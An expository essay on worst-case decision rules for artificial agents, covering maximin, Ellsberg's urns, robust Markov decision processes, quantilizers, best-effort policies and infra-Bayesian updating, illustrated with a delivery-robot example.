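# Worst-case fallback policies and the cost of too much caution

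## Deciding by the worst case

Worst-case planning is a way to choose actions without knowing which of several descriptions of the world is correct. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists all use versions of it. The decision maker works out how badly each course of action could turn out and picks the one whose worst result is best, rather than averaging over the descriptions. The attraction for an artificial agent is that, under stated assumptions, it has a guaranteed floor, a result it will not fall below. Four designs offer some kind of floor. Robust Markov decision processes and infra-Bayesian agents plan against the worst model in a set of models. Safe policy improvement bases the floor for new behaviour on the performance of behaviour already in use. Quantilizers pick at random among actions from a source that their designers assume to be fairly safe. In all four, the caution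 that produces the floor can also keep an agent in a poor outcome.

### Policies, models and returns

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, possibly at random. In its most general form, it takes the whole history and returns a probability for each action, written π(action | history). The usual model of the world is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, r, P, p₀) of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a starting distribution. The probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and action a.

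Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy by its expected return, the average total reward with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1.

An agent that knew P would simply maximise R. In practice it has an estimate P̂ from a limited record of past transitions, and a policy that does well under P̂ may do badly under probabilities close to it. The remedy is an uncertainty set, the collection of models the agent treats as possible. One natural choice is everything within a distance ε of the estimate:

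𝒫 = { P : |P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)| ≤ ε for all s, a, s′ }

Here ε can differ from one transition to the next, and it can be smaller where the agent has more observations. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets across the set:

V(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value:

choose π to maximise V(π)

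One can picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the model that hurts it most. (Finding the best policy efficiently requires extra structure in the set, usually a property called rectangularity.)

For example, a delivery robot can take a road it knows or a shortcut over a bridge that may be out. The entries are the day's earnings.

| Action | Bridge sound | Bridge out | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
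|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Maximin picks the road, since 40 beats 0. The last column uses a different yardstick. Regret is the shortfall between what the agent earned and what a stated comparison policy would have earned. With the best policy for the actual world as the comparison,

Regret(π, P) = max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P)

A robot on the road forgoes 60 if the bridge is sound, while a robot on the shortcut forgoes 40 if the bridge is out. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore means sending the robot over the bridge, whereas maximizing the worst-case payoff, using the same four numbers, means sending it by road.

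A robot that could assign a probability p to the bridge being sound would need neither rule. The shortcut would earn 100p on average, which beats the road whenever p is above 0.4.

### Uncertainty without a probability

Sometimes the decision maker has no probability to work with. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where the decision maker does not. "Knightian uncertainty" now means that the decision maker has no single probability distribution.

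The best-known argument for taking the distinction seriously comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) retell it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, using two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in urn B. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from a given urn is a given colour. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

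No probability for urn B fits those choices. Someone who would rather bet on black in A than black in B must give black in B a probability below one half. By the same reasoning, red in B must also be below one half, but the two probabilities have to add up to one.

The pattern violates the axioms of Leonard Savage, whose theory dominated the study of rational choice at the time. Under these axioms, a person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg thought reasonable people could violate them, and wrote that in such situations "many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform" to the axioms, although their behaviour is deliberate and orderly. Savage also made choices that violated the axioms when Ellsberg presented him with the bets.

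A credal set is a way to write down what such a person believes. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible without weighting one above another. The requirement that the set be closed and convex costs nothing. As Vanessa Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out, adding the limits and mixtures of the distributions already in a set leaves every action's lowest expected reward where it was. The decision rule is maximin again, with the credal set κ in the role of the uncertainty set:

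choose the action a that maximises min over ν in κ of E_ν[ r(a, b) ], where b is the unknown state

Kosoy uses this rule to price Ellsberg's bets. If the probability of red in urn B can lie anywhere between q_min and q_max, a bet on red is worth 100·q_min dollars and a bet on black is worth 100·(1 − q_max) dollars. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on urn B is worth $40, against $50 for a bet on urn A, which matches people's preference for betting on urn A. With an interval from 0 to 1, both bets on urn B are worth nothing. The price therefore depends heavily on how wide an interval the agent starts with.

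Randomising can raise the worst case. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B. Whatever the urn holds, the agent wins half the time, so the coin toss is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $40. This assumes that the urn's contents cannot depend on how the coin lands. An agent with a single probability distribution never gains from randomising, because some deterministic choice is always at least as good.

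### From Wald's rule to axioms

The rule is older than the urns. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) treated inference as a decision in which the loss depends on the statistician's choice and the true distribution. A minimax solution makes the largest expected loss as small as possible, which is maximin with the sign reversed. Wald proved that such solutions exist under weak conditions, using theorems about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to a University of St Andrews biography, the principle appears in his first paper on decision theory, and there is disagreement over how much he owed there to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

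Wald thought minimax reasonable where the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. That is advice, and a sceptic could ask what else a person commits to by following it. Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied an answer by stating conditions on a person's preferences that are equivalent to the rule. The objects of choice are acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, and acts can be mixed, state by state, in any proportion. There are six axioms:

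- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: if the person prefers f to g, mixing both in the same proportion with an act that is constant across states does not change the preference, and the converse also holds.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
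- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

Preferences satisfy the first five if and only if there is a utility function u and a non-empty closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by

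J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ]

Adding the sixth makes C unique. The proof appeared in a working paper, and Gilboa and Schmeidler published the article in 1989.

The two most important axioms are the weaker independence condition and uncertainty aversion. Standard expected utility theory uses a stronger independence condition, which allows mixing with any act, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. In the case of Urn B, a bet on red and a bet on black are equally unattractive, but an even mixture of them wins half the time whatever the urn holds. Mixing with a constant act offers no such protection, so the weaker condition permits a preference for hedges, and uncertainty aversion adds one.

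For the design of artificial agents, the axioms give a reason to minimise over a set of distributions but no guidance on which set to use. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from preferences, whereas an engineer chooses the set first and lets it determine the behaviour. Two people with the same information can have different sets, and a wide set may come from knowing little or from a strong dislike of not knowing. Ellsberg's proposal was less pessimistic than maximin. He scored an action by ρ times its expected utility under a best-guess distribution plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected utility, where ρ measures confidence in the guess. If the robot's best guess about the bridge is even odds, the shortcut scores 50ρ against a steady 40 for the road, so the robot crosses when its confidence is above 0.8. Maximin is the special case ρ = 0, and when that much pessimism is reasonable is still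 disputed.

### Three kinds of floor

Robust MDPs and infra-Bayesian agents both put a floor under expected reward across a set of models. If v is the worst-case value of the chosen policy, then

R(π, P) ≥ v for every P in the set

For the robot on the road, v is 40. This is an average, so earnings on a single day can still be lower if they vary by chance.

Safe policy improvement works from a baseline policy, an existing policy π_b whose performance the new one must at least match in the actual world P:

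R(π, P) ≥ R(π_b, P)

This promise can conflict with a floor on expected reward. Suppose the robot's current software tosses a coin each morning to choose between the road and the shortcut. The robot averages 70 if the bridge is sound and 20 if it is out. Sending the robot down the road every day raises the worst case from 20 to 40. But if the bridge is sound, average earnings fall from 70 to 40, so the new policy does worse than the old one.

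A quantilizer limits expected harm. It has a base distribution over actions, for instance the actions a human operator would take, and it samples from the part of that distribution that scores best on its own estimate of value. The guarantee has the form

expected harm under π ≤ k × expected harm under the base distribution

for a factor k that the designer controls. If one base action in a thousand does damage and k is 10, the quantilizer does damage at most one time in a hundred. How much good it achieves is a separate matter, on which this inequality places no lower limit.

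A quantilizer is the solution to a worst-case problem in which the harm function is unknown. The only assumption is that expected harm under the base distribution stays below some limit. Among the policies that keep expected harm bounded under every harm function that meets this assumption, including the worst, a quantilizer has the best estimated score. The connection is not obvious from the procedure, which samples where worst-case planners optimise and uses no set of models and no minimum.

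### Where a floor fails, and what it costs

Each of these floors holds only if the set of models includes the situation the robot actually faces. The robot's worst-case value of 40 depends on the road being open in every model in its set. If a flood can close both routes and the designer left that model out, the calculation still returns 40, but the robot earns nothing on the day of the flood. Adding the flood to the set doesn't solve the problem, because every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, and maximin gives the robot no reason to prefer the road to the shortcut or to standing still.

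A policy can guarantee its worst-case floor and still do poorly on ordinary days. Suppose the robot makes its trip every day with a discount factor of 0.99, and the state of the bridge never changes. Always taking the road is worth 4,000. The robot could instead try the bridge once, then keep using it if it is sound or return to the road if it is out. That plan is worth 10,000 if the bridge is sound and 3,960 if it is out. Maximin rejects the plan, giving up a possible gain of 6,000 to avoid a possible loss of 40. It makes the same choice every day, because the robot learns nothing about the bridge by taking the road.

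This is lock-in, where the agent stays in a low-value outcome because its own caution keeps it from trying or learning about better ones. Uncertainty sets built from data can make lock-in worse. If the set is widest around actions the agent has rarely taken, those actions have the lowest worst-case values, so the agent avoids them and the set stays wide.

An agent that plans for the worst case can still learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad state, but the agent does not know which is which. The best policy that ignores history is to toss a fair coin every time, which gives a worst-case return of about 2.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent instead tosses the coin once, observes the resulting state and chooses accordingly from then on, it is guaranteed about 4.3. Learning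 does not lower the worst-case return here because either action reveals which is which. The robot has only one informative action, and taking it leaves the robot worse off in the worst case.

Some performance measures do not detect lock-in. Kosoy studies agents that face repeated choices under credal sets and compares their reward with the maximin value. This notion of regret is weaker, but it requires assuming less about the world. If the robot's set captures the most that anyone could learn about the bridge, a robot that always takes the road has no regret by that standard. It loses 60 a day compared with the best policy for a world with a sound bridge.

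Lock-in differs from irreversible loss, which no later behaviour can make up. Learning theorists call a state that inflicts such a loss a trap. If a bad bridge dropped the robot into the river, one attempt would put the whole 4,000 at stake, and no later choice could win it back. Learning can't succeed in general where there are traps. If the first move decides everything for ever, and the good move in one world is the ruinous move in another, no policy has low regret in both. A robot in lock-in, by contrast, could leave on any morning by taking the shortcut. It earns 40 a day from the road in both versions of the example, so its earnings record doesn't show whether a bad bridge would have cost it one day's income or all of it.

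## Robust Markov decision processes

The delivery robot had to compare two worst cases to choose between the road and the bridge. Most agents make long sequences of choices, each of which affects later ones, and this makes the worst case much harder to find. With 30 states and two actions in each, an agent has more than a billion deterministic policies to choose from even if it ignores its history, and each policy can have a different worst model.

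A robust Markov decision process is an MDP with an uncertainty set of transition probabilities in place of a single estimate. Researchers have studied such models since the 1970s, but the standard way to solve them comes from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that both papers assume the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. Under that assumption, a small change to ordinary dynamic programming finds a maximin policy, which can be a fixed rule that needs no memory or randomness. But the assumption can make the agent far more cautious than its designer's uncertainty warrants.

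### One step of robust value iteration

Dynamic programming keeps a number v(s) for every state s, an estimate of the discounted reward the agent can collect from there on. The robust Bellman operator T is a rule for improving these estimates:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that Nature may choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. The ordinary Bellman operator is the same formula without the minimum.

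Suppose the robot is at a junction and γ is 0.9. The main street pays 1 at once and leads for certain to a place with a current estimate of 5. The side street pays nothing at once. It leads to a place worth 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise to a place worth 2. Nature puts as much probability as it can on the worse place, so the comparison is

main street: 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

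side street: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4

The new estimate for the junction is 5.5, and for now the robot prefers the main street. An ordinary update with the middle probability, 0.65, would give the side street a value of 6.48, and the robot would prefer that street instead.

Robust value iteration applies this update to every state, then repeats with the new estimates. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below one per cent of its original size. The estimates converge to v*, the only solution of v = Tv. For sets like these, v*(s) is the highest worst-case value any policy can have from state s, and the agent attains it by taking the maximising action in every state. Stopping early loses little worst-case value. Grand-Clément shows that if every estimate is within ε of v*, the resulting policy's worst-case value is within 2εγ/(1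 − γ) of the best possible, which is 18ε here.

If engineers build the uncertainty set by a method that captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the policy earns at least its computed worst-case value at least 95% of the time. (How large to make the set is a question for later.)

### Why the set needs a special shape

For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every node exactly once.

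In the proof, each of the network's n nodes is a state with only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. Nature may move the agent only along the network's links. The probabilities of leaving each node must add up to one, as always, and so must the probabilities of arriving at it. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at its starting node and 0 elsewhere, so Nature tries to keep it away for as long as possible. Because of the condition on arrivals, the agent comes back after at most n moves on average, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). It gets that low only if every trip takes exactly n moves, which requires a round trip through all the nodes. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a round trip exists.

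The condition on arrivals is what makes this hard. It ties Nature's choice in one state to its choices in all the others, so no state has a worst case of its own. Rectangular sets have no such ties:

- In an s-rectangular set, Nature chooses the transition probabilities out of each state independently of the other states. Within a state, the probabilities for different actions may still depend on one another.
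- In an sa-rectangular set, Nature chooses independently for every pair of state and action.

The name comes from geometry, since any permitted horizontal position in a rectangle can be combined with any permitted vertical position. The formula for T above is the sa-rectangular one. With an s-rectangular set, Nature makes one joint choice for all the actions in a state, knowing the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw. A random policy can then have a higher worst-case value than any deterministic one, and each update requires solving a small game. This used to be slow, but for several common shapes of set, Ho and colleagues now solve the problem several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than an ordinary MDP. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose the sa-rectangular form, which is more pessimistic.

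The previous section's example of two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, gives an idea of how much more pessimistic. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's best floor depends on what else the set contains:

| What Nature may choose | Highest floor |
|---|---|
| Which action leads to the good state | 4.3 |
| Any p, where one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p | 2.4 |
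| A destination for each action separately | 0 |

With the first set, one try shows which action is better. The second set adds a world with p = ½, where both actions reach the good state half the time, so experience doesn't help in choosing between them. The third set is sa-rectangular, and Nature sends both actions to the bad state.

Adding mixtures to a credal set doesn't lower the worst-case value when the agent makes a single choice. Here the value drops from 4.3 to 2.4 because the original uncertainty was about one fact, settled once, whereas in the world with p = ½ there is a fresh coin toss on every visit, and the agent can't learn the result in advance.

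The second row reflects a general result. Grand-Clément proves that if an uncertainty set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, some maximin policy ignores history. For sa-rectangular sets, this holds even without convexity. Remembering past events therefore cannot improve the best worst-case value, so an agent that maximizes this value has no reason to try an action just to learn what it does. This is one source of lock-in. It is also why learning a robust model online, a topic in work on infra-Bayesian agents, requires more than a single fixed set.

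The sa-rectangular floor would also be the same if Nature could pick new probabilities at every step, after seeing the agent's state and action. Few environments are that hostile. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's control policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

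### Ten steps at their worst

A plan has ten steps. It pays 1 if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise, and each step succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. Let v(n) be the floor with n steps to go, without discounting. The rectangular update is

v(n) = 0.90 × v(n − 1), with v(0) = 1

so the floor for the whole plan is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the agent has a safe option worth 0.6, maximin takes it.

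Nature has to set all ten steps to their lower limit at once to bring the plan's success probability down to 0.35. Suppose instead that each step has the same range as before, but at most one can be bad and the others succeed with probability 0.99. The worst-case success probability is then 0.90 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.82, and maximin chooses the plan.

| Steps that can be bad together | Floor for the plan | Maximin choice |
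|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Plan |
| 1 | 0.82 | Plan |
| 2 | 0.75 | Plan |
| 3 | 0.68 | Plan |
| 4 | 0.62 | Plan |
| 5 | 0.56 | Safe option |
| 10 | 0.35 | Safe option |

The safe option is the right maximin choice only if five or more steps can go bad together, which depends on why steps go bad. If each step independently had a one in forty chance of being bad, two or more would be bad in about one attempt in forty, and all ten in about one attempt in 10¹⁶. But if all ten steps rely on the same sensor and share a single unknown success probability, they can all go bad together. Although the uncertainty set is then not rectangular, in the worst case all ten steps still have a success probability of 0.90, so 0.35 is the right lower bound and the safe option is the right maximin choice.

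Running robust value iteration on the smaller set still gives 0.35, because the operator takes its minimum separately in each state, and a bad step is possible in each state. In effect, the calculation replaces the designer's set with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. According to a theorem in Grand-Clément, the operator gives the correct floor for a closed convex set, for all rewards, starting points and discount factors, if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

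Rectangularity can also destroy a hedge. In another example from Grand-Clément, a one-step task starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and a single unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both. In A the best action earns 1 − p on average. In B the agent can take 0 for certain, or gamble for an average of 2p − 1. If it gambles half the time, it earns p − ½ in B, and its average over the two states is

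½ × (1 − p) + ½ × (p − ½) = ¼

whatever p is. A rectangular set lets Nature use p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B. That leaves nothing to earn in A and makes the gamble in B a certain loss, so the highest floor is 0. The agent gives up a guaranteed ¼ because the set includes a combination that the designer knew to be impossible.

### Limiting how often Nature can strike

The assumption that at most one step can be bad has a formal version with the name "lightning does not strike twice". The designer supplies a nominal model, and Nature may depart from it at most k times along any one trajectory. Dynamic programming works again if the planner adds the number of departures so far to the description of the state. For the ten-step plan with k = 1, let v₁(n) be the floor while Nature still has its one departure and v₀(n) the floor after Nature has used it:

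v₀(n) = 0.99 × v₀(n − 1)

v₁(n) = min{ 0.99 × v₁(n − 1), 0.90 × v₀(n − 1) }

Both equal 1 at n = 0, and v₁(10) is 0.82. The extra computation is modest because the planner needs only k + 1 copies of each state, which is two here.

The model requires the agent to observe more. Its optimal policy may depend on how many departures Nature has left, and an agent that sees only states usually can't tell. A successful step looks the same whether its probability was 0.90 or 0.99. An agent that decides on the ten-step plan once, at the start, doesn't need to know the number of departures left, because the floor of 0.82 holds regardless. But an agent that could change course halfway would need that number to follow the optimal policy.

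Shie Mannor and coauthors generalised the idea in 2016 with k-rectangular sets. If the agent learns the true transition probabilities for some states, this may narrow down the possibilities for the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if, for every group of remaining states, at most k different collections of possibilities could be left. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state doesn't narrow down the possibilities for another. A set that allows up to K lightning strikes has k = K + 1, because the possibilities for the remaining states depend only on how many strikes are left.

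The planner then labels each state with the current collection, which multiplies the number of states by at most k, and solves an sa-rectangular problem on the larger model. Grand-Clément lists several drawbacks. The agent must see Nature's past choices of probabilities, which it normally cannot do in a robust MDP. Some ordinary sets are k-rectangular only for a very large k. The method also assumes a finite horizon in which the agent visits each state at most once, and it is unclear how to extend it to tasks that never end.

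A third kind of set, called r-rectangular, ties states together through shared causes. There are r unknown distributions w₁, …, w_r over next states, the factors, and every transition is a known mixture of them:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ_i u_sa(i) · w_i(s′)

The weights u_sa(i) are fixed, and Nature chooses each factor from its own set. For a delivery robot, the factors could be traffic and weather, with different weights on different streets. This structure is meant to exclude implausible combinations, but finding a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard in general, even with a single factor, as Grand-Clément proved with the help of ChatGPT. The problem becomes easy if rewards depend only on the current state and action, not the next state, but every memoryless policy then has exactly the same worst-case value as under the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original one.

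The reason is that Nature doesn't have to trade off harm in one state against harm in another. For any value estimates v, the worst version of a factor puts the most probability on low-value states, and it is the worst version for every state and action that uses the factor. Tying states together raises the worst-case value only when what hurts the agent in one state helps it in another, as p did in the hedge, or when the number of times Nature can do harm is limited.

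The lightning model is therefore the useful one for the ten-step plan. Its main drawback is that a designer who adopts it has to believe that bad steps are rare within a single run. That belief need not be exactly right, because the plan still succeeds with probability above 0.6 when up to four steps are bad.

### Ties among robust policies

Maximin compares policies only by their worst-case values, so it does not distinguish between policies that tie. Abate and colleagues show how much this can matter with a two-state example. The agent starts in the first state, where it earns nothing. In the second state it earns 1 per step, and after each step there it returns to the first with probability 0.5. The agent has a choice only in the first state, where action a₁ moves it to the second state with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ. The value of ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and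 0.5.

If q is the agent's probability of moving up, its return at a discount factor of 0.9 works out as

R = 0.9q / (0.055 + 0.09q)

When ξ is 0, neither action ever moves the agent and every policy earns 0. All policies therefore have a worst-case value of 0, and all of them are maximin policies. At ξ = 0.25, however, a₂ earns 4.5 and a₁ about 2.9, and a₂ is better at every ξ above 0. (The caption to the figure for this example names the policy that always takes a₁ as the better one, but the text and the algebra both favour a₂.)

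Policies can tie even when their worst case is not zero. In an example from Grand-Clément with two possible models, one maximin policy earns 1 in both, while another earns 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. There is always at least one maximin policy that no other policy improves on in this way, but the maximin rule does not distinguish it from other maximin policies.

Abate and colleagues propose a tie-breaker. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. An optimal robust best-effort policy has the highest worst-case value and is also best-effort. Such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets. In the two-state example, the only such policy takes a₂ every time.

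Their algorithm narrows the candidates in stages:

1. It runs robust value iteration and keeps every policy with the highest worst-case value. If only one is left, it is best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would have at least as good a worst case and would also be on the list.
2. It runs value iteration again on the remaining policies, this time with the transition probabilities that help the agent most, and keeps the policies with the highest best-case value.
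3. If several are left, it measures how fast each policy's value rises as the probabilities move from the worst case towards the best case, and keeps the steepest.
4. Any remaining tie goes to the policies whose value changes most slowly at the best-case end, which means that they lose the least when conditions are slightly less than ideal.

In the two-state example, the second stage is enough. The third would also be enough on its own, because the value of a₂ rises twice as steeply as that of a₁ when ξ starts to increase from 0.

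Abate and colleagues ran tests on a grid where the agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. In each direction it has two actions, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one whose probability may be lower but is never higher. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort, because it can do better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, mostly chose whichever action the model file listed first. It chose the better action in 21–23% of states when that action was listed second and in 85–90% when it was listed first. Adding a second run for the best case raised the figure to 100% every time. This roughly doubled the running time on a grid of 100 states, from 2 seconds to 4, but added only about 11% on a grid of 10,000 states.

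The team also wrote a slower program for s-rectangular sets. On 900 states, adding the best-case run raised the total time from 163 seconds to 274, while adding the comparison of slopes raised it to 172. Both methods again found the better action in every state. The grid was built to contain ties, so these results are little evidence of how often ties occur in practice, but they are a strong reason to check for them.

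A drawback of the tie-breaker is that it can make the delivery robot less cautious. When the robot's uncertainty set includes the flood, every policy has a worst case of 0. Best-effort reasoning rules out standing still, because the road earns 40 whenever there is no flood and never earns less than 0. It does not rank the road against the shortcut, since the road is better if the bridge is out and the shortcut is better if the bridge is sound. The algorithm's second stage then compares best cases and sends the robot over the bridge for a possible 100. Maximin would have sent it by road if the set had not included the flood, a remote disaster that no action can prevent.

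The tie-breaker has an effect only when the tie is exact. In the ten-step example with a rectangular set, the safe option has a floor of 0.6 and the plan a floor of 0.35, so the first stage eliminates the plan. The plan's success rate of 0.90 when every step goes well has no effect on the choice. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst-case value is within a small margin ε of the best. The plan would then qualify only if ε were at least 0.25, which is more than 40% of the floor the method is meant to protect.

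## Infra-Bayesian agents

In a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, an agent that maximises its worst-case value has no reason to explore. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's AI alignment research programme, keeps worst-case planning but lets the agent learn. The agent has many hypotheses, each an incomplete description of the world. It can give each hypothesis an ordinary probability, but it assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

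### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and revises it as observations come in. Its guarantees require the prior to give the true world a probability above zero, a condition known as a grain of truth or, in learning theory, realizability. If it holds, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins shows that the learner's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows.

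Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses three sequences of coin flips to show how a Bayesian learner can fail when none of its hypotheses is true. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this forecast converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles at ½, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. But if each run is twice as long as the last (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the forecast swings between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about ⅔ to the side that just came up, though every flip in the next run will land on the other side.

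An agent in the real world should expect that none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. It cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H, and if Bob uses one that doesn't, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learners is still an open problem.

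A commenter on Gelb's essay pointed out that complexity alone does not make something unlearnable. Suppose a hidden rule labels every network with the size of either its largest group of nodes that all link to one another or its largest group with no links between them. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose the networks can ask about one in which all n nodes link to one another. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second, so it identifies the rule. The reply was that such cases are contrived. A class that contained an exact description of the universe would hardly be feasible to learn, or even to write down. This is a judgement of plausibility, but it is hard to dispute for an agent that has to act in the physical world.

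A missing hypothesis can also cost the agent money. In Gelb's main example, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, each with an even chance of yes, and puts one of them to Bob. He can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob believes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so every bet looks favourable. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and whenever he would get one wrong, Omega asks him that one. His average result per round is

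¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1.00 = −0.475 dollars

An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid allows for every rule Omega might use to choose the question. Any fixed pair of answers has a negative value in the worst case, so she declines and loses nothing. Bob would also decline if his prior gave enough weight to an Omega that can predict him, but Ingrid has the advantage of not needing a theory of how Omega chooses. She may still be too cautious. If she tossed a coin after hearing the question, and Omega could not foresee the toss, she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average, whatever Omega did.

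### Hypotheses that leave things out

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to every action a. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) count M as true if the actual distribution over observations lies in M(a) in every round, after every possible history. The distribution can change between rounds and depend on everything the agent has done so far. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can describe the people around it only by a set of distributions, partly because their reactions to it are hard to predict.

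Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more detailed than others. Suppose every second flip of a coin lands heads, and a process too complex to model decides the rest. The hypothesis "every second flip lands heads" is true, although it doesn't predict the other flips. An agent with this hypothesis bets on heads at every second flip and declines even-odds bets on the others. The class of hypotheses has to contain something true and useful about the world, which is a much weaker requirement than containing a complete description of it.

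With prior weights w₁, w₂, … on the hypotheses, the agent scores a policy by

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ × ( min over P in Mᵢ of R(π, P) )

Nature picks the worst model within each hypothesis but has no influence over which hypothesis holds. It therefore matters a great deal whether the designer puts two possibilities into one hypothesis or into two. If a single hypothesis covers both a sound bridge and a broken one, the delivery robot stays on the road for ever. If they are separate hypotheses and the sound bridge has probability p, the values worked out earlier for its daily trips mean that it tries the bridge whenever

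10,000p + 3,960(1 − p) > 4,000

which is true for any p above about 0.7%.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Updating a credal set on observations raises a problem that Bayesians do not have. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the latest observation a probability of ½ and another gave it 1/100. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each one separately, both stay in the set and are treated equally, so the agent loses the information that one predicted far better. It may also abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt.

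For example, a street market is in either the north or the south of the town, and the delivery robot has no probability for which. A fair coin decides what kind of day it has. On an assigned day it must go north, where it earns 80 if the market is there and 20 if not. On a free day it can serve a regular customer for a certain 40, or go south, where it earns 80 if the market is there and 20 if not. Before the toss, the robot's options are

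| Plan for a free day | Market in the north | Market in the south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Go south | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best plan is to go south, because this makes up for a bad result on an assigned day. But if the coin gives the robot a free day and the robot ignores the branch that did not happen, it abandons this plan, because the regular customer guarantees 40 and the south only 20.

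The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping more than a set of distributions. Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. Its value for a payoff function f is

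λ × E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and it values f at the lowest of their values. When the agent observes an event L, every a-measure changes in two ways:

- The agent discards the part of λμ that lies outside L. What remains is smaller the less probable L was under μ, so the set still records which distributions predicted well.
- The agent adds to b the average payoff it would have received outside L, weighted by λ and by the probability of those branches.

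A final rescaling puts the set into a standard form without changing how it ranks the options.

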